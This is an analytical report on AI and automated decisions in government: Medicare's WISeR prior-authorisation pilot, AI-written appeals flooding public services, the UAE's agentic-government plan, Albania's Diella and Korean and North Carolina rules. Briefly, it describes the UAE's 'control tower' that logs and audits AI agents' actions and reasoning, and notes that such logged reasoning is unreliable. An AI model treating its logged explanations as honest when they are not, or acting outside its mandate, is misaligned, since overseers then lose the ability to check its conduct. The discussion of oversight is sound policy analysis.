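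The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model extends prior authorisation to 13 more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls this one of the largest expansions of it in the history of traditional Medicare.

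The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the scheme and chose one company for each state. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) is the fullest public account of the scheme's rules. The scheme applies to services including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS picked services that already had published coverage rules and tried to leave out any where a delay could endanger the patient. The companies apply those coverage rules and cannot change what Medicare covers.

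A company's software may approve a request without anyone looking at it, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Brennan and colleagues wanted a similar rule for Australia's disability scheme. The Medicare rule does not guarantee that the clinician spends long on the file, and critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* fear that busy clinicians will defer to the software.

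Doctors may also skip the request and treat the patient straight away. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. This can take weeks or months, and the doctor may not be paid for the treatment.

### Why a refused patient may have nothing to appeal

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. CMS explains that she can formally appeal only after she provides the treatment anyway and Medicare's regional contractor denies her claim. If she expects a denial, she must warn the patient in writing before treatment that Medicare may not pay.

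Suppose Walter Dunn, an invented 78-year-old in Ohio, needs an implant that costs $20,000. His doctor's request fails twice. To appeal, he must have the operation and risk owing the $20,000 if he loses. If he can't take that risk, he goes without the implant and has no denied claim to appeal. He is then in much the same position as the Polish jobseeker who never applied for training because her profile excluded it, although applying would have cost her nothing.

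Resubmission is cheaper and involves no bill, but it depends on the doctor. Walter cannot make his surgeon's office spend another afternoon gathering records, so his citizen override is weak unless someone else is willing to do the paperwork.

### What a refusal earns

The companies receive a percentage of the money that their refusals save. CMS counts a saving when a request never leads to a paid claim, and values it at the average payment for claims involving that service in the region over the previous 12 months. It then deducts the share of such claims that Medicare used to deny.

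If the average claim is $2,000 and Medicare used to deny 3% of them, each refusal that stands saves $1,940. A company with an assumed 10% share of the savings would earn $194 for that refusal and nothing for an approval. It can collect only once within 120 days for the same patient, service and doctor, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it must return the money if an appeal succeeds.

In explaining its safeguards for patients, CMS argues that these rules reward accuracy. Companies pay to process every resubmission, so a careless refusal may cost more than it earns. A company that makes too many mistakes can be removed from the programme, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

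The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and obtained figures showing the size of those reductions. EFF says low scores cut payments by only 5–10%, so the $194 would fall no lower than about $175. The repayment rule takes the whole sum, but it applies only when somebody treats the patient, appeals and wins. If Walter gives up, the company keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong.

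### The case for checking first

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they provide more services, and patients pay only part of the bill. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of American health spending, and another that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022. Unneeded treatment can also injure patients. For example, an operation on an arthritic knee carries the same risk of infection whether or not it helps.

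As Prendergast's argument about benefits suggests, complaints rarely reveal unnecessary treatment, so some checks should not depend on complaints. CMS can also cite an earlier programme that used prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. It reduced spending, and an evaluation found no increase in hospital admissions, emergency visits or deaths.

The financial case for the programme depends heavily on skin substitutes. They made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationwide on the programme's services in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The average payment for one skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Medicare could reduce that spending by paying less for the product, without asking a company to judge any patient's wound. The other services,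 such as spinal injections, cost about $2 billion in total, so refusing them would save much less.

### The first ten months

The best evidence on the programme's effects is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared how use of the services changed between January and June in the six states and in the rest of the country. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

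Some of the missing injections may only have been delayed. If every injection had taken place four weeks later than before, four weeks' worth would have moved past the end of June, and a 26-week count would have fallen by about 15% without anyone losing treatment for good. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients once received in about two weeks. Data for a full year should help show how much care was postponed and how much was abandoned.

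According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that doctors won approval at the first attempt for only 62% of requests, according to Washington Post reporting cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. These figures do not show how many refusals were wrong, because a doctor may have left out a document or requested something Medicare never covered.

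CMS's letters to the companies, which Hanson describes, show problems that would have hindered any challenge to a refusal. Genzeon, the New Jersey company, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in early February, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona by the end of February. Doctors in Washington received blank or incomplete letters. A doctor who doesn't know why a request was refused can only guess which record to add before resubmitting it.

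Innovaccer's software in Ohio was so far from ready that the company told CMS it would automatically approve every request until it could finish the work. Even so, in feedback from March that EFF obtained, medical providers in Ohio complained of going weeks without an answer while patients in pain had their procedures delayed.

CMS responded to several of these failures by demanding corrections and threatening to withhold Innovaccer's pay. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline, although Healthcare Dive reports that Virtix said it had not received one. Members of Congress have asked how many refusals the companies reverse after a doctor discusses the case with a company clinician. CMS planned to collect reversal figures from the companies,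 but neither its published rules nor the records EFF describes give an overall rate.

### Fewer services so far, with plans for more

The programme covers fewer services than CMS first planned. CMS postponed the prior authorization requirement for deep brain stimulation and for a procedure that relieves pressure in the lower spine, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Delays Prior Authorization for Two Services Under WISeR Model*. In November 2026 the programme still covered the original six states.

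CMS reserved the right to add companies, regions and services in later years, and its internal plans go further than its public ones. A planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions, including services that would need an urgent decision. Adding urgent services would abandon one of the principles CMS used to choose the first services. The three-day wait that is tolerable for most back injections would be too long for a patient who needs an air ambulance. CMS may not adopt these ideas, and it also plans to exempt doctors whose requests it nearly always approves, which would reduce the programme's reach.

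The programme is weaker on who decides claims. CMS created it through a notice it did not send to Congress. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found that it should have. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that the notice substantially affects the rights and obligations of patients and doctors. Hanson adds that GAO thought it "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

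In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the programme running expires on 11 December. Congress can therefore still stop WISeR, but CMS did not need a vote in Congress to start it and does not plan to seek one before adding services.

### How a high reversal rate can hide uncorrected errors

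Medicare Advantage has a much longer record of refusals and appeals. KFF's analysis of federal data for 2023 found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests, and that the plans fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals they reconsidered.

These plans are only partly comparable to WISeR. An Advantage plan receives a set amount for each member and keeps much of what it does not spend, whereas a WISeR company receives a share of each saving. Advantage plans require approval for many more services, and their members can appeal a refusal before treatment, without risking a $20,000 bill like Walter's. Formal appeals will probably be rarer under WISeR, although easy resubmission may partly replace them.

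The share of wrongful refusals that appeals correct is the chance that somebody appeals a wrongful refusal multiplied by the chance that the appeal succeeds. If those chances are 12% and 80%, then out of 1,000 people whom a plan wrongly refuses, 120 would appeal and 96 would win. The other 904 refusals would stand despite the high success rate of appeals.

The published rates cover all refusals, not just wrongful ones, and people with good cases probably appeal more often. The share of wrongful refusals that appeals correct could therefore be much higher than 9.6%. Suppose a plan refuses 10,000 requests, receives 1,200 appeals and reverses 960 refusals. Appeals could have corrected up to 96% of the wrongful refusals if there were 1,000 of them, but at most 24% if there were 4,000. The number of wrongful refusals matters more than the reversal rate, and nobody can work it out from the appeals.

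Lawyers and journalists still often treat the reversal rate as an error rate. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a lawsuit against one Advantage insurer in which the claimants said that more than 90% of refusals were overturned on appeal, and cited this as evidence that the insurer's software made many errors. Even if the alleged figure is correct, it covers only the refusals that people contested, as do the review figures for Australian aged care.

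Some people also drop out before they receive a refusal, so a count of refusals misses them. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours every three months for an injection in his spine. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that he had to make an extra trip this year because of the new approval rule. When the clinic asked him to come back to fill in a form about how he felt, he stayed at home.

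### Hearings before benefits stop

An appeal can also succeed too late. In 2009, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, Indiana's automated system cut off Omega Young, a cancer patient, for missing an appointment while she was in hospital. The calculation above would count her case as a corrected error, even though she won her appeal the day after she died.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must give welfare recipients notice and an evidentiary hearing before it stops their benefits. Someone who qualifies for welfare has little else to live on, so money that arrives after a successful appeal cannot make up for months without food or rent.

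Continuing the benefit during an appeal helps the people who appeal and may persuade more people to do so. In this example, an agency wrongly ends a $500 monthly benefit for 1,000 people, and an appeal takes four months. The 40% appeal rate in the second column is an assumption, based on the idea that people act sooner when appealing keeps next month's money coming.

| | Benefit stops at once | Benefit continues during the appeal |
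|---|---|---|
| Share who appeal | 12% | 40% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Errors corrected | 96 | 320 |
| Errors that stand | 904 | 680 |
| What each winner goes without while waiting | $2,000 | Nothing |

Most errors in the second column remain uncorrected. With a success rate of 80%, appeals would correct half the errors only if 62.5% of the people affected appealed. The rule also costs money, because people whose benefits the agency rightly ended have the same reason to appeal. If 400 of them appealed, the agency would pay out $800,000 during the four months and might never recover much of it.

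The Supreme Court later limited the rule in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Under this test, a system's high error rate should strengthen the case for an early hearing, but claimants have to prove that rate, and the agency usually knows it better than they do.

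The Contrarian, an opinion site, argues that WISeR and similar systems violate due process because they offer notice and appeal in form but not in substance. That criticism applies well to a blank decision letter. *Goldberg* applies less well to Walter's case, because it protects people who already receive a benefit, and Walter is asking Medicare to pay for something new. Curry's case is closer to *Goldberg* because he had been getting the same injections for several years before the rule changed, but Medicare decides on each injection separately.

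CMS could still use the idea without a court order. It could keep paying for an established course of treatment until a clinician has reviewed it, and treat a request as approved when the company misses its deadline. The second rule would have approved Genzeon's 459 cases in three days. It would also give doctors who bill for wasteful treatment a reason to flood a slow company with requests, so CMS would need to check a sample of these approvals afterwards.

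### When software writes the appeals

Cheap AI help could change the appeal rate. A language model can explain a refusal letter, find the rule behind it and draft a reply in a few minutes. That would help Ana answer her rent refusal and help Walter's surgeon resubmit. But people can also use the same tools to send reviewers far more text than they can read.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected evidence of such surges. They used language models to help search 12 countries, checked the results themselves, and kept 84 cases out of 2,288 candidate services. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who had publicly attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 of the 84 cases.

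In 87% of cases, the surge involved people using AI to write text while handling the rest of the process themselves. Agents that complete a whole application alone were not yet a visible factor. Submissions became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, with both changes occurring in half of the cases.

The researchers also gathered yearly volumes for 12 services from 2018 to 2025. Only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and others were already under way. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how much of the growth AI caused. The collection is also limited because it includes only services where somebody had already blamed AI. The researchers reply that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. That agreement is reasonable evidence that the effect exists, but little evidence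 of how large it is.

Schmitz and colleagues cite a report in the legal press that some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. More refusals or a change in benefit law could also have brought more people to court. Some submissions ran to over 4,000 pages. The researchers found no evidence that claimants' chances of success had improved.

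In the formula, AI help raises the appeal rate *a* but may lower the success rate *s*, so it corrects more errors only if *a* rises by a larger factor than *s* falls. Suppose the appeal rate doubles from 12% to 24% while the number of reviewers stays the same. If each reviewer spends half as long on a file and wrongly refused people now win only 40% of their appeals, the share of errors corrected is still 9.6%. If reviewers keep their old pace, a queue forms and Walter waits longer for the same answer.

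Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends largely on how the agency responds. The quickest response is to make appealing harder again. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees and similar obstacles to work, but warn that they deter poorer and less confident people first. A fee would also do little to stop people from sending very long submissions, such as a 4,000-page letter.

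In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded with their own AI tools, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments. Sorting appeals by the rule they dispute could help a tribunal notice that 300 people have the same complaint. But letting a model decide those appeals would defeat the purpose for anyone who appealed in order to reach a person.

A shorter form would help more than either. If Ana's refusal stated the income figure and its source, her appeal could be one corrected number and a pay slip, which a reviewer could check in minutes however she wrote it. Agencies have little reason to pay for that redesign while the courts pay for the appeals. WISeR makes its companies pay for resubmissions and hand back their earnings when they lose, and a legislature could likewise charge an agency for every appeal it loses. The charge would have to be high enough to matter in the agency's budget,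 but not so high that officials approve weak claims to avoid it.

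## Broad authority by decree or general statute in the UAE, Albania and South Korea

The United Arab Emirates, Albania and South Korea have used cabinet decisions, two presidential decrees and a general statute to announce or authorise much wider roles for AI than those in the American Medicare programme. The Medicare programme started without a vote in Congress, but its companies work from a published list of services and published coverage rules. Under a law like Germany's, which permits automation only by specific provision, an agency must name the decision it wants to automate. The other three governments started with AI in general and left most of the detail about which decisions to automate for later.

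### Half of the UAE's federal services in two years

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he described the goal as "autonomous execution and decision-making". During those two years the government will assess ministers, directors general and their agencies on how well and how fast they adopt the new system, and on their mastery of AI tools. None of the criteria he listed concerns wrong decisions or complaints, so a director who delays a launch to reduce errors could score worse than one who doesn't. However, the plan phases the rollout based on performance and impact, which may partly offset this incentive to rush.

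The Cabinet approved the first list of services 25 days later. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* gives only the list's four categories: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. These cover almost everyone who deals with the federal government, but they do not show whether an agent may fill in a form, recommend an answer or refuse an application. Each minister or agency head leads a team that sets the targets and indicators for that body.

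It is also unclear what counts towards the half. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that 50% was achievable if it included services that AI only assists. He was more doubtful about fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A ministry could therefore reach the target by giving its officials an assistant or by letting an agent issue rulings, although the two need very different legal authority.

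The UAE government presented its first agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. The agents work in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, as The Week reported in *Human-centric AI*. But the first phase consisted mainly of training staff and assessing which services to convert, and many projects were to go live in the next phase, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report based on the state news agency. These accounts do not include the number of cases the agents have handled, or specify whether the tax agent only selects files for auditors or also proposes what a company owes.

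The project has also spread beyond public services. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop on using agents in strategy, foresight and policy. In September the prime minister presented a Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 assistants that analyse proposed policies and legislation, recommend a course to ministers and monitor what happens to their decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Ministers still decide, but busy people may seldom depart from a recommendation, as the case of the Polish employment offices showed.

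On 25 November the Cabinet adopted a full strategy, described in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of outputs by 90%. The announcement gives no error rate for any service, so nobody can check the second target. If agencies now get 5% of cases wrong, for example, a 90% improvement could mean an error rate of 0.5%.

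### Where officials say the agents must stop

In April the UAE prime minister stressed that AI models can act without human intervention. Officials have since put more emphasis on people. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gives the slogan of the August workshop as "Human leads, AI enables". The Week's favourable feature on the project reported that officials would keep judgment over "consequential matters".

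Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said at a conference in Dubai in October that the government had mapped all its services and found about 70% where it could tolerate some use of AI. He said the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%, and the government was "not even looking at them". Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* also quotes him as calling any effect of an agent on human livelihood "a red line". He said that if an agent harms someone, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

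If the 50% target counts services the same way as the map, agencies will have to convert five of every seven that qualify. They will presumably start with the easy ones, so the pressure on the red line will come later, when a minister still short of the target has to choose from the services that remain.

Al Olama's limit would be strong if the Cabinet wrote it into a binding rule and defined "livelihood". The definition matters for work permits, which determine whether a foreign worker can keep his job. Mira, a government assistant that people will address in their own words, is due to open in March 2027 and will concentrate at first on issuing and renewing work permits and passports, along with health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). If Mira only gathers a worker's documents and passes them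 to an official, the limit may hold, but if software behind Mira rejects the renewal, it has affected his livelihood in the ordinary sense of the word. Yet Al Olama gave some document renewals as an example of low-risk work that can tolerate autonomous decisions.

Both views can be right about the same service, because approving a renewal is low-risk and refusing one is not. A map that sorts whole services into 70% and 30% does not show that difference. Finland's law accounts for it by requiring a right to review unless the automated decision grants the applicant's request.

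The government has also built a system that Al Olama calls a control tower. Every federal agent must connect to it, and it logs each action along with the agent's reasoning. People and other AI systems continuously audit the logs to check that agents stay within their authority. This is a serious safeguard because it covers every step an agent takes, although the logged reasoning is no more reliable than a language model's other explanations of itself.

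The control tower actively monitors the agents, which studies of congressional oversight call a "police patrol," and its overseers report what they find to the government. The worker whose renewal failed could use the log to show that the agent misread his employer's filing, but the announcements give him no right to see the log.

### No published route against an agent's decision

The Cabinet's announcements from April to November 2026 contain no rule that lets a person demand a human decision, obtain an explanation or appeal an agent's action. Al Olama's statement about responsibility shows the worker whom to blame but does not give him a reviewer, a deadline or a remedy.

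Other UAE law may help someone who contests an agent's decision. Agencies have ordinary complaint channels, and federal courts can hear disputes with federal bodies, although nobody has explained how either would treat a decision made by an agent. The data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, lets people object to certain automated decisions, but as enacted it does not apply to government bodies that process personal data. In May the Cabinet ordered a draft law on AI in health care that will cover legal liability and patients' rights. It has announced nothing similar for permits or taxes.

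Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, called the original plan "reckless" in an April commentary. They describe speed of adoption as a vendor's measure of success and warn of appeals that pass a person from one automated system to another. They wrote before the government announced the control tower or the red line, so their verdict is harsher than the later version deserves. Their evidence, such as Robodebt, also comes from earlier and simpler systems. But their objection about recourse still stands, because the government has not addressed it in seven months of further announcements.

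### Diella's rise from help desk to cabinet

Albania began on a much smaller scale, with a chatbot called Diella that the government added to e-Albania, its public services portal, in January 2025 to help people obtain official documents. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister in charge of public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Procurement has been one of the most scandal-prone parts of the Albanian state, and several former ministers are in prison or on trial for corruption.

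The legal texts covered much less than the announcement. President Bajram Begaj issued separate decrees appointing Rama and his cabinet. Each made the prime minister responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, Diella. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that this created a virtual ministry to oversee procurement. But the contested passages did not give Diella any powers. They did not specify which tenders the system would examine, what data it could use, or whether a contracting authority had to follow its result.

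| | Announced in 2025 | Documented by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A minister and member of the cabinet | A software platform without legal personality |
| Role in tenders | Takes charge of all public procurement | Helps to process procurement data |
| Who answers for it | Diella, as an official immune to bribes and threats | The prime minister, and whichever body holds the legal power |

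Neither the court's reasoning, as Albanian media reported it, nor the related coverage identifies a tender that Diella has decided. Officials may still have used its analysis without mentioning it. Its best-documented acts in office are public appearances, including a speech in parliament and one at a conference in Berlin.

The clearest written limit on Diella's role may be in an actor's contract. Anila Bisha lent the chatbot her face and voice, and in February 2026 she sued the government, asking the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend the virtual minister. She told reporters that she had agreed only to a digital assistant on the portal, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government called the lawsuit meaningless. If Bisha is right about the contract, it gives her an enforceable limit on Diella's purpose, which the decrees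 do not give to companies that bid for public work.

### Why the Constitutional Court left the decrees in force

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a legal basis and had given the prime minister powers that the constitution does not provide. According to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*, they also argued that only real people can hold government office, because an algorithm cannot answer to citizens.

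The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its announcement, which appears in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), goes through three possible grounds for hearing the case:

- The court can review general rules, but the passages concerned one person, the prime minister, and did not by themselves create new powers or structures.
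- It can settle disputes between branches of government over their powers, but a fifth of the members of parliament was neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one.
- It can examine whether someone qualifies for a constitutional office, but Diella does not hold one, whatever the decrees call it.

The decrees therefore remain in force, but the court did not confirm that they are constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the passages down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

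In its full reasoning, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a platform that cannot act independently and is used to process procurement data faster. It added that technology cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. Using AI to exercise those powers requires a clear and foreseeable legal framework, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), responsibility always stays with the body or official who holds the legal power.

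These principles match much of what the American court decided about the cancelled humanities grants, but they have had less effect. The American claimants had lost money, and Judge McMahon could annul a set of decisions. The Albanian case was a dispute about titles, so the judges' conditions do not order anyone to do anything. A company that lost a tender because of Diella's analysis would be a better claimant. If it learned that the contracting authority had relied on that analysis, it could argue that no clear law allowed the authority to do so.

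### South Korea's general statute

In January 2026, South Korea's parliament amended an older statute on the use of data in administration and renamed it the Act on the Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration. The new version took effect on 28 August. It gives agencies a legal basis for using AI in making policy and decisions and lets them build shared AI infrastructure, as Kim Yong-hun (2026) explains in *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?*, a newspaper report on an analysis by parliament's research service.

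Under the Act, an agency that uses AI in a decision keeps the final authority and responsibility for it. The agency must take account of privacy, bias and transparency, and ensure that training data are of "appropriate" quality. Before introducing an AI service, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

The assessment has wide exemptions. An agency may skip it for national security, defence and other highly confidential work, and for matters that are minor, or simple and repetitive. The head of the agency decides whether an exemption applies, and must first consult the interior minister but need not follow the minister's advice.

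The exemption for simple and repetitive work is the more worrying one for ordinary claimants. An agency head could have described Robodebt's averaging as simple and repetitive in good faith, and so skipped an assessment that might have caught the mistake.

The research service also found that the Act concentrates on assessing systems before launch, although their data, users and performance change later. It found that the Act does too little to establish whether a person can demand an explanation of an AI-assisted decision, object to it, or have an official decide again. Kim In-tae, the researcher responsible, recommends clear procedures for all three, and a mechanism that lets people review and correct an AI's judgment whenever it seriously affects someone's rights or duties.

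Two other Korean laws affect how serious these gaps are. Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration of 2021 permits fully automated decisions, including those made by AI, only where a statute provides for them and never where the decision involves discretion. The German rule is very similar. Unless courts read the new Act as an exception to Article 20, its broad permission should matter most for AI that advises officials.

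The other law, the data protection act, protects people affected by AI through rights of consent and information in Article 37-2, as Yang Seung-yeop (2025) notes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a paper on AI and social security. But Article 37-2 covers only fully automated decisions, and it excludes those that public authorities make under Article 20. The rights therefore do not apply when an AI system refuses someone a benefit on its own. They also do not apply when an official signs the refusal, because the decision is then no longer fully automated. In both cases the person can still use the ordinary appeals against official decisions, but those appeals do not entitle them to learn what part the AI played.

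### Duties on an agency and rights a person can use

The Korean Act places many duties on agencies but gives the people affected very few rights they can invoke. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in North Carolina. It distinguishes agency duties, which superiors enforce through the institution's own chain of command, from affected-person rights, which people can invoke themselves.

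North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework, for example, instructs state agencies that use AI to notify the people it may affect, but also states that the framework creates no enforceable right. If the rent agency in the invented case worked under this framework and sent Ana her refusal without mentioning the software, it would have broken its instructions. Its managers could reprimand someone, but Ana could not use the breach to reopen the refusal.

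The researchers examined 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI. By their cut-off on 8 September 2026, agencies had to keep inventories of their AI systems and set up oversight teams. None of the collected documents then in effect gave people an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision. The state's July roadmap recommends a public feedback channel by December 2026, disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027 and staff to handle complaints by December 2027. Each recommendation has an owner and a date, but none of those for the state's own systems names the statute or rule that would make it a right.

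In the meantime, an applicant for public assistance in North Carolina can read her file and appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing and then a court. But the researchers argue that someone who doesn't know a model scored her application has little reason to question the score.

The study also offers an explanation for the order of events. A governor can create inventories and oversight teams by executive order, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. Existing offices can also handle inventories, while a complaints body needs new staff and legal powers. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," one council member said. Nine people from one council cannot represent the whole state government, but their account fits the legal record. The explanation fits the UAE less well, because a Cabinet that can reorganise half the government in two meetings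 could presumably adopt a right to human review too.

| Government | Control inside the government | What a person can use |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Logs and audits of every federal agent; a minister's promise not to affect livelihoods | No AI-specific route in the Cabinet's announcements |
| Albania | The prime minister's responsibility for Diella; general conditions from the Constitutional Court | No route specific to Diella in the decrees |
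| South Korea | Final responsibility with the agency; an assessment before launch, with exemptions | Ordinary appeals; AI-specific rights that parliament's researchers call insufficient |
| North Carolina | Inventories, oversight teams and an instruction to give notice | Ordinary benefits appeals; no AI-specific right |

Internal duties are useful because an inventory lets an auditor find a system that no claimant has noticed, and the UAE's logs could reveal a fault on its first day. But a government can withdraw the duties it imposes. Gaikwad and colleagues note that a 2024 memorandum required American federal agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements.

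They also warn of "legitimacy before protection", meaning that inventories and public plans may win people's trust before anyone can use them to correct a mistake. They present this as a risk to test, which the dates in North Carolina's roadmap make possible. If the state publishes its inventories on time but never appoints the complaints staff, the warning will look justified.

### Speed, joined-up services and bribery

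Supporters of broad authority argue first that it is fast. Finland took about four years to go from its ombudsman's criticism to a law on automated decisions, while the UAE took less than a month to go from its plan to its first list of services. Delay also harms people, such as a worker who waits weeks for a permit that software could grant in minutes. The UAE has published ambitious targets for saving time but no results yet. The argument also doesn't apply equally to all decisions. A government can let software approve clear cases immediately and send refusals to a person, and most applicants would get their answer just as quickly.

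The strongest argument for broad authority is that some services involve several agencies. Vasudha Khandeparkar, an AI specialist quoted in Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026), gives the example of building a villa, which involves the developer's guidelines, the municipality, the utility company and several consultants. An agent could check the design against all their requirements and tell the owner at the start where delays are likely, but narrow mandates make this hard. Most people praising the plan in that article work for software vendors or consultancies, but the problem they describe is real.

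Much of that benefit comes from sharing information, though, and a government can authorise sharing without letting an agent decide anything. In April the UAE Cabinet also adopted a policy of collecting data once and using it across agencies. Under that policy an agent could assemble the villa owner's file while the municipality's engineer still rules on the permit. But when data is shared, one wrong entry can spoil applications in several offices. Even a general statute may not deliver the benefit. South Korea has one, but its agencies largely decide for themselves whether to put data on the common platform, and they can refuse requests where another law protects secrecy or restricts what the data can be used for.

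Rama argued that Diella, being software, could not take bribes or favour relatives. This argument has some force in procurement, because an official has fewer chances to sell a contract when a program ranks bids by a published formula. But an official can still take a bribe before any bids arrive and, for instance, specify a hospital scanner that only one supplier makes. The program would then award the contract to that supplier even if it ranked the bids correctly.

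People also build and run the program. Diella belongs to AKSHI, the state information agency, which reports to the prime minister. Kosmo reports that in December 2025 special anti-corruption prosecutors placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors allege that the two steered contracts to companies close to them and used threats to keep competitors away. The allegations are unproven and concern the agency's own contracts, not Diella's output, but they weaken the claim that a tender is safe once software handles it. To check that claim, a losing bidder would need the formula, the data and the scores for her tender. A narrow mandate could require the government to publish these, but the decrees on Diella do not mention them.

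## Proposals for holding an AI agent to its legal mandate

The decrees on Diella gave losing bidders no list of the software's powers to check its work against. A precise list would have helped them, but it would not have controlled the software. A statute binds the public body that runs an agent, but what the agent can actually do depends on its instructions, its training, and the data and tools that engineers connect it to. Software can therefore depart from the law without anyone intending it, as when an Australian system kept cancelling jobseekers' payments after Parliament had changed the law.

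### From a bylaw to a set of permissions

Suppose a city wants an agent to handle permits for café tables on the pavement, and under its bylaw a café gets a permit if it has a food licence and liability insurance and leaves 1.8 metres of pavement clear. The licensing officer may accept less space on a quiet street, and may refuse the permit or attach conditions if a neighbour objects. The council authorises the agent to do the part of this work that needs no judgment, and engineers turn that authority into settings.

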